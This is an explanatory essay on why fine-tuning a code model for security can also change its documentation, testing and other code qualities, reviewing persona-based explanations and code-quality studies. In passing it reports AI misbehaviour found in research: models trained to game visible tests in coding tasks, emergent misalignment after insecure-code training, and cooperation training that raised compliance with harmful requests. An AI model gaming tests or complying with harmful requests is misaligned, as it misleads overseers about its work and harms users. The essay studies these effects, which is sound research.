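# Co-occurring quality markers in training code as an explanation for transfer between code qualities

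## What needs explaining, and what are the candidate explanations?

Developers sometimes give a code-writing language model extra training aimed at a single quality, such as security, and other qualities of its code may change as well. Take a model that already writes Python competently, and train it further on a few thousand pairs of fragments like this one, so that it comes to prefer the second version:

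```python
# before
cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{username}'")

# after
if not username.isalnum():
    raise ValueError("username must be letters and digits")
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (username,))
```

The first version is open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters a database command in place of a username and the database runs it. The second version rejects odd usernames and passes the rest to the database strictly as data, using a parameterised query. Neither version has a docstring (a short description at the top of a Python function) or a unit test (a small program that checks one piece of code). Yet when the trained model is asked for a function unrelated to security, such as one that averages temperature readings, it adds an unrequested docstring and test more often than it did before the training. This section considers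 why.

The case is an illustration with simplified details, but *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a roughly similar measured result. Six code models were fine-tuned to cope with task descriptions full of typos and rewordings. Their average score also rose from 6.00 to 6.67 out of 10 on Pylint, a program that checks Python code for likely errors, poor style and missing documentation. The gain was much the same regardless of the kind or share of typos in the training data, and the paper suggests that fine-tuning itself was responsible. However, on one model, CodeGen-2B, warnings about missing docstrings rose from 12 to 22 after ordinary fine-tuning but fell to 4 after fine-tuning with the altered descriptions.

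### How a model learns to write code

In pretraining, the first stage of training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next small piece of text in a very large collection of existing code and documentation. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Generation and Training* that this material gives a model broad programming knowledge but also contains noise, obsolete interfaces and insecure habits. The prediction task needs no labels that separate good files from bad. The model learns which things tend to occur together, and these can include quality markers, the observable features that go with good code, such as a docstring, a unit test or a parameterised query. The corpus association between two markers is their measured statistical relation in the pretraining code.

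Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. For security, the set typically pairs vulnerable code with a corrected version. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes the underlying assumption that enough corrective examples will lastingly shift the model's internal representations toward safer patterns. SafeCoder, one such method, takes its pairs from recorded vulnerability fixes in open-source projects. Updating every weight on narrow data can also make the model lose abilities outside the target, a known problem called catastrophic forgetting.

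In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a task instead of copying example answers. A scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, trained two models this way, with a reward for code that passed its tests and drew no warnings from static analyzers. A static analyzer is a program, such as Pylint, Bandit, or SonarQube, that reports likely defects in code without running it. Whatever the method, the examples or rewards are the training signal. The quality they demonstrate or reward is the target dimension, and all other dimensions are untargeted.

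### Four kinds of quality, and why tests settle only one

A quality dimension is one respect in which code can be good or bad. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 (2023) divides software product quality into nine characteristics. Kadam uses four that researchers can assess from the code itself.

| Dimension | What it means | Typical markers | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The code gives accurate results | Right output on ordinary and unusual inputs | Tests that the model has not seen |
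| Maintainability | Other people can change the code effectively and without wasted effort | Docstrings, clear names, idiomatic style, simple structure | Analyzer warnings, complexity counts, ratings by people or models |
| Efficiency | The code stays within limits on time and resources | Suitable data structures, no repeated work | Running time, memory or instruction counts against a reference solution |
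| Security | The code keeps data from people without authorisation and withstands attack | Validated input, parameterised queries | Analyzer warnings, trial attacks |

Documentation and test coverage fall mostly under maintainability, since both help the next person change the code safely. A study can also measure them as separate dimensions.

Passing tests depends directly on correctness and on little else. A test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the output with the right answer, so deleting every docstring doesn't change the result, and neither does an injection flaw unless a test includes a hostile input. In practice, working code is often insecure. Kadam cites BaxBench, a benchmark of server programs, where attacks succeeded on around half of the programs that worked correctly. In Kadam's own runs on SusVibes, a set of tasks from real code repositories, leading 2026 systems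 produced working but insecure code on about four tasks in ten. Another study in Kadam's review, on C# tasks, found almost no correlation between correctness and structural quality (r = 0.075).

The other dimensions can also vary independently. He et al. give the example of a short web registration page with three faults: its database query is open to injection, it calls a function that current versions of the pandas data library no longer support, and its database operations have no error handling. Fixing the query would not fix the other two faults. This independence makes the opening case puzzling, because writing a safe query does not require writing a docstring.

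### What counts as transfer

Transfer is a change in a quality dimension that neither the training signal nor the prompt targeted. In the opening case, the target dimension is security, and the extra docstrings and tests are the transfer.

Transfer is hard to establish because training examples can show qualities other than the one they are labelled for. If the corrected fragments had come from tidy projects and included docstrings, the model could have learned to write docstrings directly from the examples. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) met the same problem outside code in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They used prompts or training to push three language models toward 24 traits, one at a time, including spitefulness, cooperation and certainty, and measured how far the other traits moved. This movement, which they call spillover, was about a quarter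 of the movement in the intended trait over 237 successful runs. They concede that their examples never isolated a single trait, because any natural answer gives hints about many kinds of behaviour, so they cannot say how much of the spillover came from the models and how much from the data.

Hunter and colleagues also trained copies of each model on examples designed to teach nothing in particular. On Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, this training shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. The security experiment needs a similar control, a copy of the model trained on the same number of code fragments with no safety content. If that copy also starts adding docstrings, the safety examples did not cause them. The Pylint gain in the robustness experiment looks weak on this point, because the choice of training data seemed to matter so little.

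Direct measurements on code are scarce. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code and found only 70 that measured any quality dimension beyond their target. Training does not necessarily carry over even within the quality it targets. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found that fine-tuning reduced security weaknesses more consistently than prompting, but the fine-tuned models also introduced some new ones.

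### Correlation or concern

Suppose the docstrings and tests are real transfer, caused by the safety examples. The co-occurrence explanation traces this transfer to the pretraining code. On this view, well-maintained projects tend to validate their input and to document and test their functions, while neglected projects tend to do little of any of these. A model that has learned this pattern and is then trained to validate input also becomes more likely to write the docstrings and tests that usually came with validation. This could happen through a source type, a hidden category of code origin, such as "well-maintained repository", that a model can infer from text and that predicts many markers at once. An exact account of how correlation in the data leads to a change in behaviour needs a probability model, and whether public code has the pattern at all has to be measured.

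If the co-occurrence explanation is right, training a model on code that validates input should also change the qualities that accompany input validation in the pretraining data, whether or not those changes improve the program. The model would add a docstring and a test even to a script that the user will run once and delete. A quality not associated with input validation in the pretraining data would not change, even in a program that badly needs it. And if code with careful input validation happened to be slow in the pretraining data, the training would make the model's code slower, including code that never receives untrusted input.

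The concern explanation is that the model is disposed to work out what would make the particular code it is writing good, and to do it. This definition covers only the model's behaviour, not whether it has feelings about its code or experiences of any kind. A model is concerned in this sense if its choices follow the program's needs as they change from task to task. A concerned model would leave the test out of the throwaway script, or at least write fewer tests there than in a library that other people will maintain. It would avoid needless computation in code for a battery-powered sensor, although no safety example involved power. If asked for a program that handles medical records, it would make the program delete its temporary copies of them, even if public code that validates its input seldom does so.

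Both explanations fit the opening case equally well. Docstrings and tests plausibly accompany input validation in public code, and they are also useful for most functions that someone intends to keep, so an increase in them is poor evidence for either explanation. The explanations predict different results only where the qualities that usually accompany the trained marker differ from what the program needs. The two explanations may also be compatible, if a disposition to serve a program's needs can itself consist of learned correlations.

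### Three other candidates

The model may have become more capable overall. Kadam found that across thirteen current models, maintainability and security rise with capability, while efficiency does not. A general capability gain could therefore improve several qualities at once without any specific link between safe input handling and docstrings.

The quality measures may overlap. Pylint checks for missing docstrings, badly chosen names, risky error handling and syntax errors, and an improvement in any of them can raise its single score. The separate counts for each problem can also mislead. Pylint cannot check for docstrings in a file it cannot parse, so part of the rise in docstring warnings on CodeGen-2B may have occurred only because 8 syntax errors disappeared.

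The model may instead be responding to a request for quality in the prompt or to cues in the code around the gap it fills in. Kadam points out that the RACE and NoFunEval benchmarks state the quality requirement in the task, so they measure how well a model follows instructions rather than what it does by default. A file in which every existing function has a docstring could act as an implicit request for quality.

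If several code qualities improved together because the model became more capable, that would still be transfer, but with a different cause. If the measures of those qualities overlap, or the prompt asked for quality, there may have been no transfer to explain.

### What depends on the answer

A company might train its model on secure code, find that documentation and tests also improve, and then want to use the model for the battery-powered sensors without having checked efficiency. If the training produced concern, the company has some reason to expect efficient code, because the sensor program needs it. If the improvement came from co-occurrence, better documentation doesn't give the company that reason. Whether efficiency improves then depends on whether efficient code and validated input appear together in the pretraining data, and where they rarely do, the company has to train or test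 for efficiency separately. General capability would be no better a reason to expect efficient code, since efficiency was the dimension that did not rise with capability in Kadam's comparison.

The same uncertainty applies to unwelcome changes. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow flawed task. In the best-known example, a model trained to write insecure code then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. Training toward a harmless-looking target can also have harmful side effects. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned their three models toward cooperation, all three became more willing to comply with harmful requests.

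## How could correlations between markers produce transfer?

According to the co-occurrence explanation, a model learns during pretraining to estimate what kind of project a piece of code came from, because it needs some estimate of this to predict the code well. Fine-tuning may then change what kind of project the model's own code resembles.

### Prediction rewards guessing the author

Suppose a code model is predicting the second half of a Python file. The functions in the first half validate their arguments, have clear names and handle errors explicitly, and a new function has just begun. If people who write this way usually write docstrings too, a docstring is more likely here than in Python code generally. A model that can tell careful files from careless ones will predict both better, so pretraining favours learning the distinction.

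Language models learn from text by many people with conflicting beliefs and aims, but a single document usually comes from one person at one time. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model therefore learns to infer some properties of the likely author as it predicts the text, and that these inferred properties then influence what it writes.

Andreas illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements (type A), a third believe another set (type B), and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists ten statements by one author without giving the author's type. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles and had it generate new ones. Of these, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted type B, and 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. A linear probe, a simple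 classifier that reads a network's internal activations, recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy from the fifth item of an article. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for type A articles, it produced type A statements 89% of the time.

Andreas's example from real text is a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer liked the product. It matched reviewers' ratings, simplified to good or bad, 92% of the time, and fixing it at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Andreas cautions that the encyclopedia network holds no beliefs of its own, and that real models infer the author behind a text much less cleanly than the toy one did.

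The same idea has a standard mathematical form. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) treats a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt as inference about a hidden concept behind the text. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes the resulting prediction as a sum over possible hidden sources. Each term is the probability that a source would write the next piece of text, multiplied by the probability, given the text so far, that this source is the right one.

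### Two sources, with invented numbers

With only two sources, the sum is short enough to do by hand. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that 30% of the functions in the pretraining data come from well-maintained projects (W) and 70% do not (N), and that four markers occur at these rates:

| Marker | In W | In N | Overall | Expected next, after one secure function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
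| Secure | 80% | 30% | 45% | 56.7% |
| Documented | 90% | 20% | 41% | 57.3% |
| Single quotes around strings | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hand-tuned inner loop | 10% | 20% | 17% | 14.7% |

Out of 1,000 functions, 300 come from well-maintained projects, and 240 of those are secure. Of the other 700, 210 are secure. So 240 of the 450 secure functions, or 53.3%, come from well-maintained projects. A model that has just read one secure function should therefore raise its estimate of the probability that the code is from a well-maintained project from 30% to 53.3%. Docstrings appear in 90% of functions from well-maintained projects and 20% of the others, so the model's estimate that the next function has a docstring rises from 41% to 57.3% (0.533 × 90% + 0.467 × 20%).

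The quotation mark style is equally common in both sources, so its probability doesn't change. Hand-tuned loops become less likely, even though they may well make a program faster, because the neglected projects in this imaginary data contain more of them.

The benefit to prediction can be measured in bits of uncertainty, where a fair coin toss has one bit. With only the overall rate of 41%, the uncertainty about whether a function is documented is 0.98 bits. Knowing the source as well would reduce this by about a third, to 0.65 bits on average. The same estimate of the source helps predict every other marker that differs between W and N, so learning to estimate it can improve a model's predictions a good deal during pretraining.

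### From reading code to training on it

So far, the model's estimate of the source has come only from reading the current file, and it returns to 30% for the next one. But in the opening case, the extra docstrings appeared in a function for averaging temperatures, and the prompt contained no secure code. If the co-occurrence explanation is right, fine-tuning changed the starting estimate.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the training of AI assistants in similar terms, and credits the idea to Andreas, among others. In this account, pretraining teaches a model a range of possible characters, or personas, and each later training example is evidence about which character the assistant is. The example shifts weight toward characters who would probably have given the trained answer and away from those who would not. The co-occurrence explanation applies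 the same reasoning to kinds of code instead of characters. Marks and colleagues say they don't know how complete their account is, even for assistants.

Fine-tuning could also teach the marker alone. Suppose the trained model writes secure code 90% of the time. It might have learned to write secure queries whatever the source, in which case documentation stays at 41%. A change in P(W) alone can't raise security to 90%, because even W code is secure only 80% of the time, but it could explain part of the increase. If P(W) rose to 0.6, secure code would rise to 60% and documentation to 62%, and the other 30 points of security would have to come from learning the marker directly.

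Optimisation will tend to raise P(W), along with anything else that makes secure code more likely. There is also some evidence that fine-tuning works on distinctions the model already learned in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. These formed early in pretraining, and vectors taken from early versions of a model still steered the finished assistant. This leaves open whether a direction for "well-maintained repository" behaves the same way.

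Transfer depends on the details of the training data. The corrected fragment in the opening case is secure but has no docstring, a combination typical of neglected code in the invented data. Of the 1,000 functions, 192 are secure and undocumented, 24 from W and 168 from N. If the model were simply trained to imitate such fragments, P(W) should fall from 0.30 to 0.125 and documentation from 41% to about 29%.

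The opening case avoids this problem because it used pairs. The two versions of the fragment differ only in security. Both lack a docstring, so the missing docstring cannot explain why one is preferred. About 80% of W functions are secure, compared with 30% of N functions, so learning to prefer the secure version pushes the model toward W. The co-occurrence explanation therefore predicts opposite side effects from two training methods that use the same corrected fragments, at least where the fragments are whole functions that could have had a docstring.

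The prompt matters for a similar reason. If every training prompt explicitly asks for secure code, even a careless programmer will usually write it. If the rates of secure code are then, say, 95% in W and 90% in N, one secure function raises P(W) only from 0.30 to 0.311, which makes documentation barely more likely. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why adding a request for insecure code to the training prompts can prevent emergent misalignment.

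There is better evidence on the related question of whether a trained habit stays tied to the prompt it was learned under. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 copies of two small models. Each copy learned one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins or gaming the visible tests in a coding task, under a single system prompt (the standing instruction placed before the user's message). Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while some habits learned under more unusual prompts stayed tied to those prompts. The further a prompt moved the model's activations from their default state, measured before training, the narrower the habit tended to be, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models.

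Zhao and colleagues also tested this by intervention. They first trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default, and then taught it to game tests under that prompt. When they skipped the first step, gaming was 18.5 percentage points more common under the playful prompt than under others, but the difference vanished when they included it. By analogy, security training under a plain coding prompt should be more likely to alter a model's general habits than the same training under an instruction to act as a security auditor. However, these experiments measured one habit across prompts, not whether a second habit changed alongside it.

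### The proportionality rule

The two-source model gives a formula for how far each marker should move. Write P(j|W) for the share of W code that has marker j, and P(j|N) for the share of N code that has it. The overall rate of the marker is

P(j) = P(W) × P(j|W) + [1 − P(W)] × P(j|N),

which can be rearranged as

P(j) = P(j|N) + P(W) × [P(j|W) − P(j|N)].

If fine-tuning changes P(W) and leaves the rates within each source alone, the first term stays fixed. That leaves

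change in P(j) = change in P(W) × [P(j|W) − P(j|N)].

In the example, P(W) rises by 0.233. Documentation has a gap of 0.7 between the sources, so it should rise by 16.3 percentage points. The quotation marks have no gap and do not change. The hand-tuned loop has a gap of −0.1 and falls by 2.3 points.

Nobody can measure P(W) directly in a real model, but comparing markers doesn't require knowing it. If unit tests had a gap of 0.35, half that of documentation, their frequency should change half as much, whatever the change in P(W). The comparison must exclude the target marker, because the training may also have taught it directly.

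The sources in the pretraining data are also hidden, but there is a way around this too. In the example, 57.3% of secure functions and 27.6% of insecure ones are documented, a difference of 29.7 points. This equals the documentation gap of 0.7 multiplied by 0.424, the difference in the probability of W between secure and insecure functions. The multiplier is the same for every other marker. So a researcher can measure how strongly each marker is associated with secure code in public repositories and use this to predict the relative sizes of the shifts before any fine-tuning, which makes the rule usable as a behavioural test.

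### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes a single hidden category and markers that are independent of one another within each source. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true of real code.

The independence assumption can fail even among W projects. A well-maintained project may run an automatic check that requires both safe queries and docstrings, so the two tend to occur together. Suppose 95% of secure W functions and 70% of insecure ones are documented, which keeps the overall W average at 90%. The probability of documentation after one secure function is then 60%, slightly above the 57.3% that the rule gives. An error of that size hardly matters, but a strong direct link between two markers could produce transfer without any change of source type.

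A second hidden category does more damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are three kinds of code:

| Source | Share of code | Secure | Documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web services | 20% | 90% | 40% |
| Scientific libraries | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| One-off scripts | 60% | 30% | 20% |

The web services and the scientific libraries are both better documented than the scripts, and someone could reasonably call both well maintained. Yet training on one secure function lowers the expected rate of documentation from 38% to 36%, because it shifts weight away from the libraries, which are the best documented. If training continued until nearly all the weight was on web services, the rate would rise to 40%. So even the direction of the transfer can depend on how far the training goes.

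With several sources, the rule multiplies the change in each source's weight by the marker's rate in that source, then adds the results. This is more realistic, but with enough hidden sources the rule could explain almost any pattern of transfer after the fact. It makes a testable prediction only if researchers fix the sources, or the associations they count in the code, before they look at the fine-tuned model.

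Measurements of a related kind of transfer partly fit the rule. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models on answers with a particular fault, such as unsafe medical advice, then counted how often the same fault appeared in other fields, such as do-it-yourself advice. In all 14 pairings of a trained and an untrained field that they report for ordinary fine-tuning, the fault rates in the two fields rose together along roughly one line shared by all five models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along that line, as expected if a single underlying quantity drove both rates.

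But the line is straight only after a probit transform, which stretches out rates near 0% and 100%, whereas the two-source model gives a straight line in plain percentages. The slope also depended on which layers the researchers trained. Between medical and do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. In the two-source model, the slope depends only on the pretraining data, so the choice of layers should make no difference. It made almost none for excessive flattery, the other fault they studied. A shared quantity may well exist, but for unsafe advice the training method also affects how much else changes with it.

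### Truthfulness as a precedent

The closest worked-out precedent concerns truth in ordinary language. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) used Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model from that year, to study why a model's activations can separate true statements from false ones when nobody labelled the training text. They proposed that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that a model groups these sources into a "truthful persona". Since no single source is right about everything, the grouping connects truth in medicine to truth in law.

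To test this, they fine-tuned Alpaca on four fifths of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested it on the other 164 questions, which were factually unrelated to the training questions. For instance, learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help anyone work out whether a single day's weather reflects the climate. The table gives the share of truthful answers with 95% confidence intervals.

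| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automated judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BigBench misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% ± 7.4 | 31.7% ± 7.1 | 54.2% ± 10.7 |
| True answers | 74.4% ± 6.6 | 58.0% ± 7.5 | 59.4% ± 10.5 |
| False answers | 9.8% ± 4.5 | 6.7% ± 3.8 | 30.7% ± 9.9 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% ± 6.5 | 15.2% ± 5.4 | 45.3% ± 10.7 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 21.3% ± 6.2 | 49.2% ± 10.7 |

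Joshi and colleagues used two ordinary question-and-answer collections, TriviaQA and MS MARCO, as controls, with the same number of examples from each. Most questions in these collections lack well-known false answers, so training on them gives a model practice in answering questions but little evidence about whether the source is truthful. If practice had caused the improvement, the models trained on the controls should have improved too. Neither did, and the one trained on TriviaQA became less truthful.

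The result on BigBench, a separate benchmark, is weaker. Truthful training raised the score from 54.2% to 59.4%, but the intervals overlap heavily, so the gain could be chance. Untruthful training lowered the score to 30.7%, well outside the overlap. So only the effect of untruthful training clearly carried over to a different set of questions. Joshi and colleagues also mention that many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. A model that had only learned to say "no" more often would do well on the TruthfulQA test questions, including those from categories it had not trained on.

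Some of their other results suggest that the fine-tuning drew on something already present in the model. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the data worked as well as using four fifths. A linear probe could also predict from the question alone, somewhat better than chance, whether Alpaca would answer truthfully.

The second half of the paper is closer to the two-source model, because there the researchers controlled the pretraining data. They trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic written by imaginary agents. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, applying an operator to 3 and 2 might give 5 if the agent was right (addition) and 1 if the agent was wrong (subtraction). The main experiment had seven agents, A to G, and four operators. In the training data, A, B and C used all four operators, while D, E, F and G used only the first three. The researchers then tested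 what the model predicted for D, E, F and G on the fourth.

In one version of the data, A and B were truthful on nearly everything and C on almost nothing, so the truthful agents formed a cluster. The model extended this pattern to the fourth operator, answering truthfully for G, who had been truthful on the other three, and falsely for D, who had not. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful on only two operators, with little overlap, so there was no such cluster. Every operator still had a truthful user in the data, but the model no longer generalised consistently. It even gave false answers for G, the most truthful of the four, because the fully observed agent whose record most resembled G's was wrong about the fourth operator.

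If quality markers correspond to operators and repositories to agents, training toward either secure or documented code will reliably bring the other only if the same repositories in the pretraining data supply both. Plenty of secure code and plenty of documented code in separate repositories would not be enough.

Joshi and colleagues also used probes to examine the small model's activations just before it answered. The probes could recover both the true and the false result, whichever agent was speaking, and much more accurately than the result of an unrelated operation. It seems the model computed both answers and then chose between them. Fine-tuning of this kind would only have to change the choice, which may be why so few examples were enough. Similarly, a competent code model can already write a function with or without a docstring.

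Each equation in the arithmetic setting began with a label naming its agent, which made the source easier to identify than in real text. A code model has to infer the source from the code. Joshi and colleagues also warn that they did not identify the features that truthful sources share. These features might be spurious, such as a formal tone that tends to accompany truth, in which case a model could learn to sound reliable without learning much about being right. A code model could similarly learn to produce repositories that look careful but have docstrings that describe the function wrongly and tests that check nothing.

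### Later developments

Later researchers have mostly built on the persona hypothesis rather than rerun the Alpaca experiment. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed both the agent labels and any difference in style. Each training example contained two facts, such as a capital city and someone's nationality, and the two answers were either both correct or both random, so the only clue to the second answer's reliability was whether the first was right. Small transformers memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but they began to represent whether an example was true, and to lower their confidence after a false first fact, only after about 7,500. So a source type need not depend on surface style, although Ravfogel and colleagues stress that theirs is one possible mechanism among several.

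They also tested a real model, Llama 3 8B, which gave the correct answer a probability about four and a half times lower when false sentences came before the question than when true ones did. Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened, and an accurate article can report that several things did not happen.

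*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) raises a problem with how such experiments measure a preference for truth. Suppose half the answers to a question in the training data are correct, and the other half are spread evenly over ten errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05, so the correct answer scores higher than any single error, even without a persona. The arithmetic experiment avoids this problem because each equation had only one false answer. Studies of code are more exposed to it because there are many ways to write an unsafe query, so comparing one safe version with one unsafe version could overstate a model's preference for safe code.

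All of this work follows one quality, truthfulness, across topics, whereas the docstrings in the opening case are a different quality from the one that was trained. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to the opening case in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained four base models toward one value at a time, using 49 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its models, and measured how each training run shifted the model's choices on 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values was almost no help in predicting these shifts in advance, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's activations when it acted on the two values predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.45, where a measure of this type could have reached at most about 0.89.

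This is roughly what we would expect from the co-occurrence explanation, since on that view transfer follows learned associations between behaviours and depends little on what the concepts have in common. But two values could produce similar activations for reasons other than appearing together in the pretraining text, and we can't tell from the activations alone which reason applies. Synthetic experiments that vary the pretraining mix, such as those in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), give more direct evidence on this question.

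## Do quality markers occur together in public code?

In the invented two-source example, docstrings were about twice as common in secure functions as in insecure ones. The most direct way to check for this pattern in real code would be to count how many functions with safe database queries also have docstrings and tests, using a large sample of public functions. The closest studies compare whole projects or files, and they often measure a development practice or count analyzer warnings instead of measuring the quality itself. Most of the associations they found between different qualities are positive but weak, several are close to zero, and a few are negative.

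### Technical debt and security

Technical debt is the extra work that shortcuts in code create for whoever changes it later, so code with a lot of debt is hard to maintain. If good qualities occur together, such code should also be less secure.

Apostolidis, Siavvas and colleagues tested this on popular Java projects from GitHub in *On the capacity of Technical Debt to indicate security issues*. They took the 500 projects with the most stars and kept the 414 that their tools could analyse without errors or warnings. A project's debt score was the share of its classes that a trained classifier rated as high in technical debt. Its security score combined the rates of several kinds of static analyzer warning per thousand lines of code.

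Projects with more technical debt had lower security scores, with a correlation of −0.277. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation, and researchers usually call those between 0.1 and 0.3 in either direction weak. Apostolidis and colleagues cite an earlier study of 50 projects that found a strong relation. They counted warnings per line, which removes the simplest effect of project size, but they did not adjust for age or popularity.

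The combined score also hides differences between kinds of warning. Projects with more debt had moderately more warnings about null pointers, where a program may try to use a value that isn't there, and slightly more about resources such as files left open. But they had fewer warnings in the category "misused functionality", and debt had no relation to warnings about logging. If a model learned these associations, training it to write code with less debt should reduce null pointer faults and increase misused functionality.

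Apostolidis and colleagues also compared 783,486 individual classes and found a moderate correlation between likely debt and the number of security warnings. Some of this correlation probably comes from class length alone, because a long class has more room for both problems. This time they counted warnings per class instead of per line, and the data used to develop the debt classifier included measures of class size. One of their example classes has 120 lines, no security warnings and a 2% probability of high debt, while another has 399 lines, 83 warnings and a 24% probability.

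A correlation also doesn't mean that fixing one quality fixes the other. Apostolidis and colleagues cite a user study in which developers cleaned up code using SonarQube's quality warnings, and researchers checked whether this removed security flaws reported by a second tool. They found some overlap but concluded that security needed changes beyond general improvements to the code.

### Large files and security bugs

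Length matters even more in *Predicting Software Security Bugs Using Machine Learning and Quality Metrics* by Diouf, Toe and colleagues (2026). They collected 7,685 security bugs with known fixes from seven sources, including the main package collections for Python, JavaScript and Java. They labelled a file as buggy if a security fix changed it, which gave them 33,294 buggy files to compare with 305,148 other files from the same projects.

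The median buggy file had 54 executable statements, compared with 16 for other files. Its total cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through the code, was 24, compared with 8. Buggy files were larger and more complex in all seven sources. Because both groups came from the same projects, project age or popularity is unlikely to explain much of this.

File size could explain a lot of it, though. Any change to a project is more likely to touch a long file than a short one, and at least a quarter of the files in the comparison group had no executable statements, so they had little chance of containing a bug. The average complexity of a file's functions is better evidence, because it doesn't automatically grow with file length. Its median was 3 in buggy files and 1 in the others. Diouf and colleagues warn that size and complexity don't cause security bugs, but tend to accompany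 problems such as rushed development and too little testing.

In *Towards Modeling the User-perceived Quality of Source Code using Static Analysis Metrics*, Dimaridou, Kyprianidis and colleagues found that problems also occurred together in 102 popular Java projects. They trained a classifier to pick out classes with unusual measurements, and it rejected about 10% of all classes. On average, the rejected classes had more violations in all eight categories they checked. Rejected classes averaged 50 documentation violations, compared with 12.5 in accepted classes, and 21 violations for duplicated code, compared with 4. They also had eight times as many violations for excessive size, and the comparison doesn't adjust for size.

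Testing whether untidy code is less secure line for line requires controlling for length, but a language model learns from code without that control. If secure files in the pretraining data tend to be short and simple, the model can learn that, and training it toward security could make its code shorter and simpler. This would be real transfer, although it wouldn't explain extra docstrings. In the opening case, however, the prompt asked for a function that averages temperature readings, which largely fixes the code's length. For a task like that, the association between markers in functions of similar length is more useful, and neither of these studies measured it.

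### Tests, reviews and automated checks

Well-maintained projects are supposed to use several safeguards at once. Khatami and Zaidman (2024), in *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development*, checked this in 1,454 Java projects, all with more than 100 stars, at least 10 contributors and at least 200 proposed changes. They looked at four practices:

- test coverage, the share of the code's branches that its tests run
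- code review, where other developers comment on a change before it goes in
- static analysis
- continuous integration, where a server automatically builds and tests each change

| Pair of practices | Correlation | Without extreme review rates |
|---|---|---|
| Test coverage and code review | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Code review and static analysis | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.12 |
| Code review and continuous integration | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.10 |
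| Static analysis and continuous integration | 0.10 | – |
| Test coverage and static analysis | 0.02 (not significant) | – |
| Test coverage and continuous integration | 0.02 (not significant) | – |

The figures don't adjust for size, age or popularity, and coverage was available for only 310 projects. They also depend heavily on a few unusual projects. Removing 106 projects with extreme review rates halved the largest correlation and made two others statistically significant.

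Correlations this weak would produce little transfer. In the data that Khatami and Zaidman plotted, 79% of projects with a static analyzer also used continuous integration, compared with 67% of those without one. If a model had learned only this association, fine-tuning it from never imitating projects with analyzers to always imitating them would raise its use of continuous integration by only 12 percentage points. The true association could be stronger than measured, because Khatami and Zaidman detected analyzers by their configuration files, and a project can have such a file without running the tool.

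Among the 50 most popular and active projects, 70% had a static analyzer, compared with 38% of the whole sample, and 48% reviewed code intensively, compared with 30%. These projects look like the sort of hidden category that the co-occurrence explanation requires. But continuous integration was no more common in them (62%) than in the whole sample (63%), so the category doesn't predict every practice.

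A practice may also be a poor indicator of the quality it is meant to protect. Khatami and Zaidman cite a study by Kochhar and colleagues that found no clear relation between test coverage and bugs found after release. If that is typical, a model could learn to write more tests, along with other markers of careful code, without its programs having fewer bugs.

Barros, Jesus and colleagues, in *Exploring the Impact of DevOps and Agile Practices*, compared development practices with the code in 57 popular Java projects. They counted a project as agile if developers committed changes at least every fifteen days on average, and as using DevOps if it had configuration files for automated builds or releases. The two practices tended to occur together, as 25 projects used both and 15 used neither. An association this strong would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0023).

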